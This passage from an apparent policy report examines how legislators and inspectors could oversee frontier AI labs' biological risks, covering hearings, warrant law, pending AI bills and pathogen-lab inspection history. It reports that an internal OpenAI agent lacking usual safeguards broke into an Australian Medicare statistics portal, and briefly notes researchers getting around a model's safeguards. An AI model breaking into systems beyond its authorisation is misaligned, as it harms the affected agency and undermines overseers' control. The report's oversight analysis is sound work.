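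Dario Amodei gave the same subcommittee a more specific warning in July 2023. He said that within two to three years AI might be able to supply the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks, so that many more people could carry them out. Hong's novice trial and Anthropic's later ratings of its own models have neither confirmed nor refuted that forecast. Amodei based the forecast on a study that Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity experts but published only in outline, so the senators could not check it.

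A House subcommittee returned to AI and biology in December 2025. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) includes highlights in which members asked outside specialists broad questions, such as how AI could be used for good. One member asked what Congress should do next, and a witness gave a usable answer by naming government policies on dangerous research that were still unpublished. Such a hearing can help members write a law, but none of the highlighted questions concerned what a particular company's model could do.

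OpenAI's appearance before an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October 2026 was more productive, largely because members asked about one incident with known dates. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. The committee had asked for the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Altman declined and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

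Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Asked why nobody had called a minister, he said that staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical contacts, which was "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. These admissions were useful, though OpenAI had already apologised publicly the week before.

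Other answers were incomplete. When one member asked whether staff had used AI to write the notification email, Kwon did not think so and offered to check. According to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, the Guardian then reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the text. The point is minor, but the committee could have settled it by requesting the drafts beforehand.

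Altman's absence mattered more. When he met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, OpenAI had known about the breach for weeks and had not yet reported it. The obvious question was whether Altman knew at the time, and he was the best person to answer it.

The agent that broke into the portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. An executive could therefore have described ChatGPT's protections accurately without saying anything relevant to the incident. The same problem arises with biology whenever a lab has a more permissive version than its public product.

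Anthropic sent its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, who said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government systems. This is more informative than a general assurance, but its value depends on whether the search would have caught such a breach. A committee could ask Anthropic to show this by running the same search on incidents it already knows about.

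A better record came seven weeks later, on 23 November, when a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the events day by day. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, four weeks before the email. The papers also embarrassed the government by showing that the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. Because they came from the government's files, they could not show what OpenAI's staff had told one another in the four weeks before the email.

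Six days after questioning Kwon, the committee urged the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that the committee also wanted the government to monitor the risk of people using AI to develop biological weapons. On 10 November the government announced plans for compulsory independent evaluation, incident reporting and a new regulator, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Ministers had already intended to legislate, so the hearing was at most part of the reason for these plans, but Kwon's public support for compulsory reporting will make it awkward for OpenAI to oppose that part of the law.

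### Are hearings just theatre?

Campbell called the 1994 hearing "theater bordering on circus", and he had a point. Time's *Scandal* describes six hours in which members interrupted the witnesses, ridiculed them and all but accused them of lying. Members of Congress want news coverage, and an angry speech is more likely to get it than a question about the date of a memo.

Past cases give only modest support to defenders of hearings who argue that a false answer under oath exposes the witness to prosecution. The Justice Department investigated the tobacco executives for perjury but charged none of them. The executives had testified about their beliefs, so prosecutors would have had to prove that they believed something else. Prosecution can also fail when a witness flatly denies a fact. The baseball pitcher Roger Clemens told a House committee in 2008 that he had never used steroids. Prosecutors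 charged him with lying, and a jury acquitted him in 2012.

Sworn testimony can still hurt a company in other ways. The perjury inquiry into the tobacco executives grew into a wider investigation of whether the industry had defrauded the public. The Justice Department sued in 1999, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had committed fraud by, among other things, denying that nicotine was addictive and that they manipulated its level in cigarettes. Her ruling drew on decades of internal documents and public statements, so the 1994 testimony was at most a small part of the case.

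Truthful testimony can also create legal risk for a company. When a Senate committee chairman said he would call tobacco executives to admit that nicotine was addictive, the Los Angeles Times article *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag* noted that such testimony would raise difficult legal issues for the industry. People suing the companies could have quoted it in court. The executives took the oath seriously enough to ask the chairman, before the 1998 hearing, not to swear them in as a group, but he refused.

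Requiring executives to testify under oath is worthwhile on balance, but it deters false answers only when evidence could later disprove them. There is little legal risk in testifying that "we take biosecurity extremely seriously." An executive who lies about whether any of the company's models had passed a certain test by a certain date could be charged, because prosecutors usually have five years to bring a case and a former employee may produce the test results before then.

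### Writing questions with checkable answers

The format of a public hearing favours the witness. A House member's five minutes include the time the witness spends answering, so a witness who gives two-minute answers faces only two or three questions from each member, and the next member often changes the subject.

House rules let a committee have its staff question a witness for up to an hour in total, split equally between the parties. The House Judiciary Committee did so in September 2019 with Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, after he had spent hours arguing with members. In 30 minutes, a lawyer for the majority played recordings of his interviews and got him to concede that he had not always told the truth to the media.

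The wording of a question matters as much as the time available for it. The table shows how a committee might word three of the six questions an overseer needs answered.

| Subject | Weak question | Checkable question | Document to demand first | Follow-up to an evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do with its safeguards off | "Could your AI help someone make a biological weapon?" | "Of all the models your company had on 1 March, released or not, which scored highest on your biology tests with refusals and filters off? Which of your own thresholds did it pass?" | Full results of every such test in the past year, including abandoned tests and outside testers' reports | "You have described the product that customers use. Did any internal model score higher? Yes or no?" |
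| Attempts at misuse | "Do you monitor for misuse?" | "From January to June, how many accounts did you ban over biology? How many did you report to a government agency, and how many days after detection?" | A case log without customers' names, showing when the company detected, banned and reported each account, plus its written rule for reporting | "You say you found no serious cases. What share of conversations did you search, and how many planted test cases did the search miss?" |
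| What leaders knew and decided | "Did safety come first when you released this model?" | "Who approved the release, and on what date? Had that person read the full biology test report? Who objected in writing?" | Minutes, drafts of the risk rating, staff objections and the list of people who received each | "You do not recall the memo. Your name is on its distribution list. Who briefed you that week?" |

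The checkable questions ask for a date, a number or a name, and the answers can be checked against the documents in the fourth column. The questions also cover every model in the company, so it is harder for a witness to give an answer that is true only of the public product. An executive may fairly say that he does not remember such figures, so the committee should send the questions a week or two in advance. That leaves little excuse for answering "I don't know", as Jensen Huang did so often.

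A witness can say in an open session which thresholds a model passed. The test questions and the model's answers should be discussed only in a closed session, with a security-cleared specialist sitting beside the members.

The chief executive should testify last, after committee staff have deposed the person who ran the biology tests, the head of the team that investigates accounts, and someone who sat in the meeting where the company approved the release. If the head of testing says that she warned the chief executive in April, the committee can ask him about that conversation. If he testifies first, he can say that nobody raised a concern, and the committee will have no testimony to challenge him with. Some employees may be reluctant to contradict their employer, so staff should question them separately and without the company's lawyers, though the company will resist this. An employee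 who wants a lawyer should have one who does not also represent the company.

Witnesses will still promise to check some points and reply later. Before the session ends, the chair should read out each promise and set a date for the written answer. The committee should also ask which employee will prepare each answer, so it knows whom to question if the answer is incomplete.

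## Giving inspectors the legal right to enter and examine

A congressional committee can subpoena testimony and documents, so it can order the head of an AI company to describe a model. It cannot send anyone into the company's offices to examine the model, and no statute lets it apply for a search warrant. Members who want to visit a frontier AI laboratory need an invitation from the company, which decides what they see.

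A committee cannot solve this problem by borrowing an agency's staff. In 1935 Hugo Black's Senate committee on lobbying went through thousands of private telegrams at the telegraph companies' offices with help from the Federal Communications Commission. A federal appeals court held in *Hearst v. Black* (1936) that the agency had acted without legal authority, but refused to order the committee to give up the material it had obtained. Compulsory inspection therefore requires an agency with statutory power to inspect.

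Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 is probably the closest current federal law comes to such a right. It lets the president inspect a company's records and premises to administer the Act. President Biden relied on the Act in October 2023 when he ordered developers to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Using section 705 to look for biological misuse would stretch a law about industrial supply, and the power lapses if Congress does not renew it.

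Without a right to inspect, the government has used less targeted powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users until the department lifted the controls later that month.

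### When officials need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and since 1967 the Supreme Court has applied its warrant rule to routine safety inspections. Roland Camara, a tenant in San Francisco, refused to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* the Court agreed with him, but it made the warrant, now called an administrative warrant, easy to get. Inspectors can show a judge a reasonable plan for choosing buildings, based for example on age or the time since the last visit, without having to suspect anything about a particular building. On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court extended the rule to businesses and overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to open his locked warehouse to a fire inspector.

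The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let inspectors enter almost any workplace without a warrant. In 1975 Bill Barlow, who ran an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, turned away an inspector who had neither a warrant nor a complaint about the firm. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). The government argued that requiring warrants would deprive inspectors of surprise, and the Court replied that they could get a warrant beforehand without telling the company. Surprise matters at an AI laboratory because staff could delete messages and logs within minutes of hearing that inspectors were coming.

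Officials can get some information without a warrant. An agency with the right statutory power can subpoena documents if the demand is relevant and reasonably specific, and the company can ask a court to review the demand before it faces a penalty. Officials who use a public chatbot as any customer would are probably not conducting a search. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Court held that a detective who bought magazines in a shop open to the public had not searched it. But officials can covertly test only released products this way.

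The Court has also let inspectors enter a few closely regulated industries without a warrant, on the theory that anyone who goes into such a business expects them. *New York v. Burger* (1987) set the modern test. Police officers had searched a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law on vehicle dismantlers and found stolen cars and parts. The Court upheld the search and laid down three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
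2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant, which means that it tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail. The Court struck the rule down five to four. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that in 45 years the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public, and ordinary licensing and hygiene rules were not enough to make them closely regulated. Outside the exception, an owner must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand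 before being punished for refusing it.

### Would an AI laboratory count as closely regulated?

The argument that AI development would count as a closely regulated industry, open to inspection without a warrant, starts from danger, which the Court found missing from the hotel business in *Patel*. By rating its current models High, OpenAI has in effect concluded that they could help a novice create a known severe biological threat. The industry's youth doesn't rule out warrantless inspection either. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court remarked that it would be absurd if a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never face such inspection merely because its regulation was recent. Lower courts have also applied the exception beyond the four industries the Supreme Court has recognized, for example to drug manufacturers.

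The argument against applying the exception to frontier AI laboratories is that they are hardly regulated. The exception rests on an existing body of detailed rules, and Congress has not written one for AI. Most of the work in these laboratories is ordinary software engineering, and experts still dispute how much the models would help an attacker. An inspector who opened the account logs would also read the conversations of customers, who have their own privacy interests. *Burger*'s second condition, that warrantless inspections be necessary, is another difficulty, since a warrant obtained in secret preserves the element of surprise.

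Today, a court would probably side with companies that objected to an inspection without a warrant. It might decide differently if Congress had passed a full licensing law, but an agency would have little reason to take that risk, since an administrative warrant requires only some paperwork and a short wait. An agency that inspected without one and later lost in court could be barred from using the evidence, and perhaps lose the inspection programme as well.

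### What the statute should contain

A law drafted on the assumption that the exception does not apply would need at least the following.

- A named agency, a definition of the companies covered, and an explicit reference to biological misuse, so that nobody can argue that virology tests are outside the inspectors' remit.
- Separate rights to see premises, records, staff, models and weights. For a model, inspectors need the version with its safeguards off, plus computing time and an engineer to run it. They will rarely need to take away a copy of the weights.
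- Coverage of models that the company uses only internally, and of cloud providers that store the weights.
- A published, neutral plan for routine visits, which a judge can rely on when issuing a warrant. A serious incident or a credible complaint from an employee should justify an extra visit.
- Warrants without notice to the company where notice would put evidence at risk.
- A fast hearing for a company that objects to a demand for records, with a duty to preserve those records in the meantime.
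- Private interviews with staff, and protection for those who talk.
- Penalties for refusing entry, destroying records and lying to inspectors. They should rise with the company's revenue, because a fixed fine that would ruin a start-up means little to OpenAI.
- Prison terms for inspectors who leak, and an exemption from freedom-of-information requests for biological test results.

### Trade secrets and licences

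AI companies will say that inspection exposes their most valuable secrets. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which a pesticide maker objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's plans to disclose its safety data and use them to judge rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it takes them. Whether it had taken Monsanto's depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted the data. The statute did so from 1972 to 1978, and Monsanto could claim compensation for data submitted in those years. It had no claim for data submitted after 1978, because it no longer had that guarantee and submitted the data anyway to sell its products.

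An inspector who reads a secret and keeps it confidential is therefore unlikely to have taken property. Publishing the secret is riskier for the government. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The Supreme Court has also limited how far *Monsanto* reaches. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of a farmer's crop. The Court noted that raisins, unlike the pesticides in *Monsanto*, are not dangerous. An AI model that its own developer rates High in biology seems more like those pesticides than like raisins.

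Congress could also make inspection a condition of a licence. The Supreme Court accepted something close to this in *United States v. Biswell* (1972), reasoning that a gun dealer who takes a federal licence knows that inspectors will come. After *Patel*, a licence alone does not remove the need for a warrant, since Los Angeles hotels had licences too. But an agency that is refused entry can suspend the licence or delay the next approval, which gives the company a reason to let inspectors in. The government would first have to build a licensing system, and this pressure would not work on companies that train models without a licence, which are the ones inspectors most need to find.

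### What current laws and proposals allow

The table compares the main laws and proposals as of early December 2026. None of them clearly gives a government official the right to enter a frontier AI laboratory and examine its models.

| Law or proposal | Who may look | At what | Notice and penalty | Biology named? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 | European Commission and experts it appoints | Records and the model, including source code; not premises | Written request with a deadline; fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only in the preamble | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
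| California's SB 53 | Nobody; the company reports to the state | Published safety plan, incident reports, risk summaries | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; up to $1 million per violation | Yes | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody; the company reports to the state | Published safety plan and incident reports | Incident reports within 72 hours; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Yes | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
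| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Records, code, training data, model and weights; not premises | On request; at least $1 million a day | No | Introduced September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and verifiers; officials get their reports | Records, staff and systems | On request; up to $1 million per violation per day | Yes | House bill, July 2026 |
| Sanders–Casar bill | New Department of AI | Development plans and models; no entry power in the sponsors' summary | Approval before release; up to 20 years in prison | Yes | Introduced September 2026 |
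| Senate draft on blocking models | Still in dispute | Still in dispute | Company could challenge a block in court | Yes, according to one negotiator | No text published by mid-September |
| Cantwell framework | Government and independent testers, and auditors | Whatever they need to assess risks | Audit before release; no penalty specified | Yes | Outline, October 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private evaluator registered with the Commerce Department | The company and its models | Danger reported within 72 hours; a judge could halt release | Yes | Proposal to lawmakers |
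| White House order and accord | Government testers; an outside auditor | Models the company chooses to share; internal controls | None | No binding duty | Voluntary, 2026 |

The EU has the strongest powers in force. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must give the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets its AI Office test the model. The office can ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. That wording could probably support testing the model with its safeguards off. Article 93 lets the Commission require the company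 to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

None of the three articles mentions premises. The omission looks deliberate, because the EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission enter the offices of very large online platforms, seal rooms and ask staff to explain algorithms. Article 75 of the AI Act may offer a way round it. It gives the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority, including unannounced visits, over systems such as chatbots that a company builds on its own model. No one has tested whether the office could use such a visit to investigate the underlying model. In any case, European officials could not force entry to an office in San Francisco.

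California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and both states' laws name biological weapons. The states can punish a company that breaks these duties, but neither law provides for officials to inspect the company for violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, in which private auditors would examine the company from inside, but the state would still rely on a report.

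#### Handing the model to the government

The most demanding federal bill on access to models is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It covers any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Energy Department could require the developer to hand over code, training data and weights, and its testers would try to break the model's safeguards in classified conditions. A company that did not comply could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill provides no new money. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory role, but calls the combination of compulsory disclosure and penalties "a de facto regulatory scheme". A summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn lists a programme of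 the same name in a wider bill on children's safety online.

Delivering the weights would reduce the need to visit for testing, but it would create another copy that could be stolen. It also would not show how well the company protects its own copies. The bill also has two legal weaknesses. It offers no hearing before the fines start, which leaves it open to challenge under *Patel*, and it contains no confidentiality rules of its own. The text does not mention biology, though the testers could probably include it under the "risk of weaponization" by terrorists and foreign adversaries.

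#### Sending in private verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by California Republican Jay Obernolte, comes closer to inspection, but private bodies would do the inspecting. Every large developer would pay for an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety plan. The largest, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the plan is good enough, which the annual audit does not cover.

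Both would get access to records, staff and systems. The company could stop the annual auditor from taking notes or copies, but any restrictions on the licensed verifier would have to be narrowly designed to protect business secrets. The verifier would report to the department at least every six months, and within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could read the unredacted report and its supporting materials and order an extra assessment, but they would have no right to inspect the company themselves. The commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days while deciding on a longer order. Deliberately violating such an order could bring ten years in prison.

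The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes biological weapons but makes an exception for information available elsewhere in substantially similar form. A company could argue that this exempts a model that only explains published virology. Yet most of the uplift that worries experts comes from help applying published knowledge, such as working out why an experiment failed. The drafters should make clear that the exception does not cover such help.

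Using private verifiers may not avoid the Fourth Amendment either. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. A verifier who holds a government licence and enters under a statutory right of access could also count as the government's agent.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this field, including any duty to give auditors access to model weights. If verification proved weak, California could not require stronger verification.

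Anthropic's own draft has a similar structure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which cites Politico, the laboratory may pay the evaluator as long as the payment does not affect the evaluator's independence. The draft covers risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes that include bioweapons. If the evaluator found such a risk, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could halt the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first and the company would go to court later. That order makes more sense for a model that thieves could copy in hours, although it puts more trust in a politician.

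#### Approval before release

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill would go furthest. Developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced model and win approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to help design biological weapons. Companies would need a charter, in effect a licence, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), and the threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in the other two bills. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, proposes an agency that would monitor frontier systems at every stage, but does not explain how its staff would gain entry to laboratories. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress,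 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and President Trump could still veto it after the Democrats take over.

Sanders did include inspections in an earlier bill on data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would let the energy secretary issue subpoenas and conduct inspections to check facts such as a data centre's water use, noise and wages. It would not give officials the authority to ask how the computers inside could help a bioterrorist.

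Other proposals leave the question of access open. Amy Klobuchar is negotiating a bill on biological and nuclear threats with Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz. It would let the government block an unsafe model, and the main dispute is over who runs the tests, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that would give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents, as MeriTalk reported. The framework is an outline, but Cantwell is in line to chair the committee in January. A House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in some emergencies, with fines of up to $20 million a day, but the department would still need a way to learn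 of the emergency.

Bills in the current U.S. Congress that are not law by 3 January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They could then add the missing right for inspectors to enter laboratories. Congress never voted on S. 5616, a December 2024 bill that would have created a federal office to review advanced models for biological and other extreme risks. Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the homeland security committee, was one of its sponsors.

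### The case for voluntary checks

The Trump administration has preferred cooperation with developers. In June 2026 the president signed an order creating a voluntary process for them to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors.

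The best argument for this approach is speed, because the government can start testing a new model as soon as the company agrees. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year of the first licence becoming available.

A company may show testers more if nothing it reveals can be used as evidence to fine it, and spies could steal any additional biological test results that the government keeps on file. Supporters also worry about China. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins the race for superintelligence "wins", and rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI.

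These are good reasons to keep voluntary testing, but they do not show that it is enough. A tester who depends on an invitation sees only the models the company offers, for as long as the company allows, and has no remedy if the company withdraws the invitation when the results become embarrassing. Casar said that companies setting commitments by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". A voluntary system can also penalise openness, since a company that lets testers in may get bad headlines that a rival avoids by keeping them out.

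A right of entry need not slow companies down. Requiring approval before release can delay a product, but inspectors can check records or the security of model weights without doing so. Voluntary tests could continue while an agency wrote its rules. Competition with China is partly a reason for inspection, because a foreign government that stole an American company's weights would close much of the gap at once, and inspectors could find the weaknesses that make such a theft possible.

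Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, has called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". The United States could not carry out its side of such an agreement if American companies could lawfully refuse to admit inspectors. Congress dealt with the same problem in its 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets the government ask a judge for a warrant if an American chemical plant turns away international inspectors.

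## How pathogen laboratories and biological weapons programmes have been inspected

Congress has given no agency a clear right to enter an AI laboratory, but since 2002 two agencies have had the right to enter American laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. These agencies' inspectors mostly deal with people who want to follow the rules. International inspectors in the Soviet Union and Iraq faced governments that were hiding weapons, and had to rely much more on defectors and paperwork.

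### The Federal Select Agent Program

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates several dozen pathogens and toxins, called select agents, including the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and ricin. Congress created it in 1996, after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and strengthened it after the anthrax letters of 2001. The CDC and a branch of the Department of Agriculture run it.

A laboratory that wants to keep a select agent must first send the Federal Select Agent Program a declaration listing the agents, the people who will handle them, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. Inspectors visit to check the declaration before the programme issues a certificate, which lasts at most three years. The laboratory also needs approval for later changes, such as a new room or a new research aim. The programme approved 960 such changes in 2024, according to its annual report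 for that year, the latest available. A few kinds of experiment need separate permission in advance.

The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access, and repeats the check every three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 organisations had approval. The FBI's checks excluded 18 people that year, seven because they were in the country illegally and six because of serious criminal convictions. Four appealed and lost.

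These checks look for fixed legal grounds, so they would miss a trusted employee with a clean record. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years and would probably have passed a records check. He died before prosecutors could charge him.

The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, some announced and some not. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a review by the Government Accountability Office, describes how inspections work. One or two inspectors can cover a simple laboratory in a day, while a large one may take ten people a couple of weeks. Inspectors work through checklists, read safety plans and training records, interview staff and examine the rooms. In February 2017 the programme decided that all its verification visits, the checks between renewals, would be unannounced.

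Inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program aim to send the laboratory a final report within 30 working days, or a warning within ten if they find something that needs urgent action. In 2025 the programme issued 164 final reports, 88% of them on time, and two urgent warnings. That autumn's government shutdown, which limited the programme's work for 43 days, caused nearly all the delays.

The programme can respond to violations in several ways.

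| Response | When the programme uses it | Times used in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | Systemic problems that the laboratory agrees to fix under supervision | 1 new plan |
| Suspension of all or part of the registration | Danger to health or safety | 0 |
| Revocation of the registration | The most serious or repeated failures | 0 |
| Referral for investigation and possible fines | Serious violations | 1 |
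| Notice to the FBI | Losses, thefts and other security problems | 14 |

Fines are uncommon and fairly small. Demske's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2015), testimony by the chief counsel to the health department's inspector general, covers 2002 to July 2015. In that period the CDC referred 68 cases, and the inspector general found violations in 30, fined 20 organisations a total of $2.4 million and sent ten warning letters. Five of the letters went to federal laboratories, which the inspector general had never fined because the money would only have moved from one part of the government to another.

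The whole programme cost about $26.5 million in the 2016 financial year, or less than $100,000 for each of the 276 laboratories then registered. It reports no deaths among the laboratories' workers since 2003 and no known illness among the public from the laboratories' work. That is a good record. The programme also cites the small number of violations as evidence that most laboratories comply, but this is less convincing because the number depends on what inspectors look at.

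### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, irradiated anthrax spores to kill them before sending them to laboratories working on defences against biological weapons. On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that its sample contained live spores. Dugway had made 86 batches since 2004 and still had 33 of them. Its laboratory retested those 33 with a new CDC method and found live spores in 17. GAO puts the total at 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors over those years, and nobody fell ill. More than half of the recipients had got their samples second-hand from another laboratory.

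Dugway had issued a "death certificate" for every batch, and inspectors had visited the site during those years. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) explains why they missed the problem. They read the written procedures and checked the building's condition, but did not review how staff produced the spores. Laboratories prepared extensively for announced visits and tended to cut back their work with select agents while the inspectors were there. The inspectors also came only every two or three years.

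Checking more carefully that staff followed the protocols might not have stopped live anthrax spores from leaving the building, because the protocols were faulty. A Pentagon review in July 2015 found that staff appeared to have followed them, but that they had "inherent deficiencies", according to Defense One's *You’re Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015).

The Army's investigators, who reported in December, were harsher about the staff. They found that some had not always followed the rules, and that some had manipulated or carelessly prepared the records behind the death certificates. During a five-day visit in August, the Army team had taken its own samples to check whether the procedures worked, and had found a serious problem, contamination outside the sealed area of one laboratory. The CDC inspected again the following week and suspended Dugway's registration for anthrax, then for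 all select agents.

In April 2007, another customer had already found live anthrax in a shipment from Dugway. The CDC discovered that Dugway's own test had shown live spores and that staff had ignored it. More than two years later, the inspector general told Dugway by letter to examine its practices. If officials had retested the other batches in 2007, they might have found the problem eight years sooner, though they did not yet have the testing method that the CDC developed in 2015.

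Demske recommended that inspectors be able to interview anyone who had worked with a select agent and to have suspect material tested independently. He also wanted a ban on destroying the records that laboratories must keep. New rules in January 2017 required laboratories to validate their methods of killing pathogens. GAO could not establish how many times such methods had failed from 2003 to 2015.

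### The infections at Texas A&M

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after helping to clean a laboratory chamber. Later that year, three other workers tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university was legally required to tell the CDC about such incidents immediately, but did not. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, uncovered them in 2007 by requesting the university's records under Texas law. The CDC suspended the university's work with select agents that June, and in 2008 the university paid $1 million, about 40% of the fines in Demske's total.

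The programme relied on laboratories to report their own accidents. An inspector who only looked at the rooms could not have seen a past infection, because the evidence was in medical files, emails and the memories of the people involved. An inspector could have found it by comparing the accident reports the CDC had received with the university's health records, or by asking laboratory workers in private whether anyone had been ill.

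A rise in reported accidents can therefore be a good sign. In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases, which include needlesticks and spills as well as escapes from containment. Laboratories outside the programme, such as hospital laboratories that had unexpectedly found a select agent in a patient's sample, sent 190 of these reports. The programme also received nine reports of lost material. One laboratory recovered what it had lost, and the other eight cases were record-keeping errors.

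### Who inspects the inspectors' own laboratories?

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture both have laboratories that the programme must inspect. To reduce the conflict of interest, they agreed to lead inspections of each other's laboratories. But GAO found that Agriculture's inspectors led at least three inspections of their own department's laboratories in 2015. Officials said they had overlooked a change to the agreement. An AI inspectorate could face a similar conflict if Congress put it in a department that also promotes the industry or buys its models.

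GAO also criticised how inspectors spent their time. Because Congress designed the programme to stop terrorists, inspectors counted vials and checked inventories, and laboratory staff complained of long record reviews to confirm that "Rob" was the registered "Robert". Experts told GAO that this did little to prevent theft, because someone could remove a tiny amount from a vial and grow more without changing the count. The programme did not check whether laboratory procedures worked, which it considered the laboratories' responsibility. Agriculture officials said the programme emphasised security because it is easier to check for a lock on a door than to measure whether people work safely.

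GAO now lists all 11 of its recommendations to the programme as implemented. The two agencies confirm before each visit that neither is leading an inspection of its own laboratories. They also schedule visits according to a laboratory's size, the agents it holds and its past violations. But GAO had asked them to work out which activities were most dangerous. Scoring whole laboratories is more useful for choosing which ones to visit than for deciding what to examine there.

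### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

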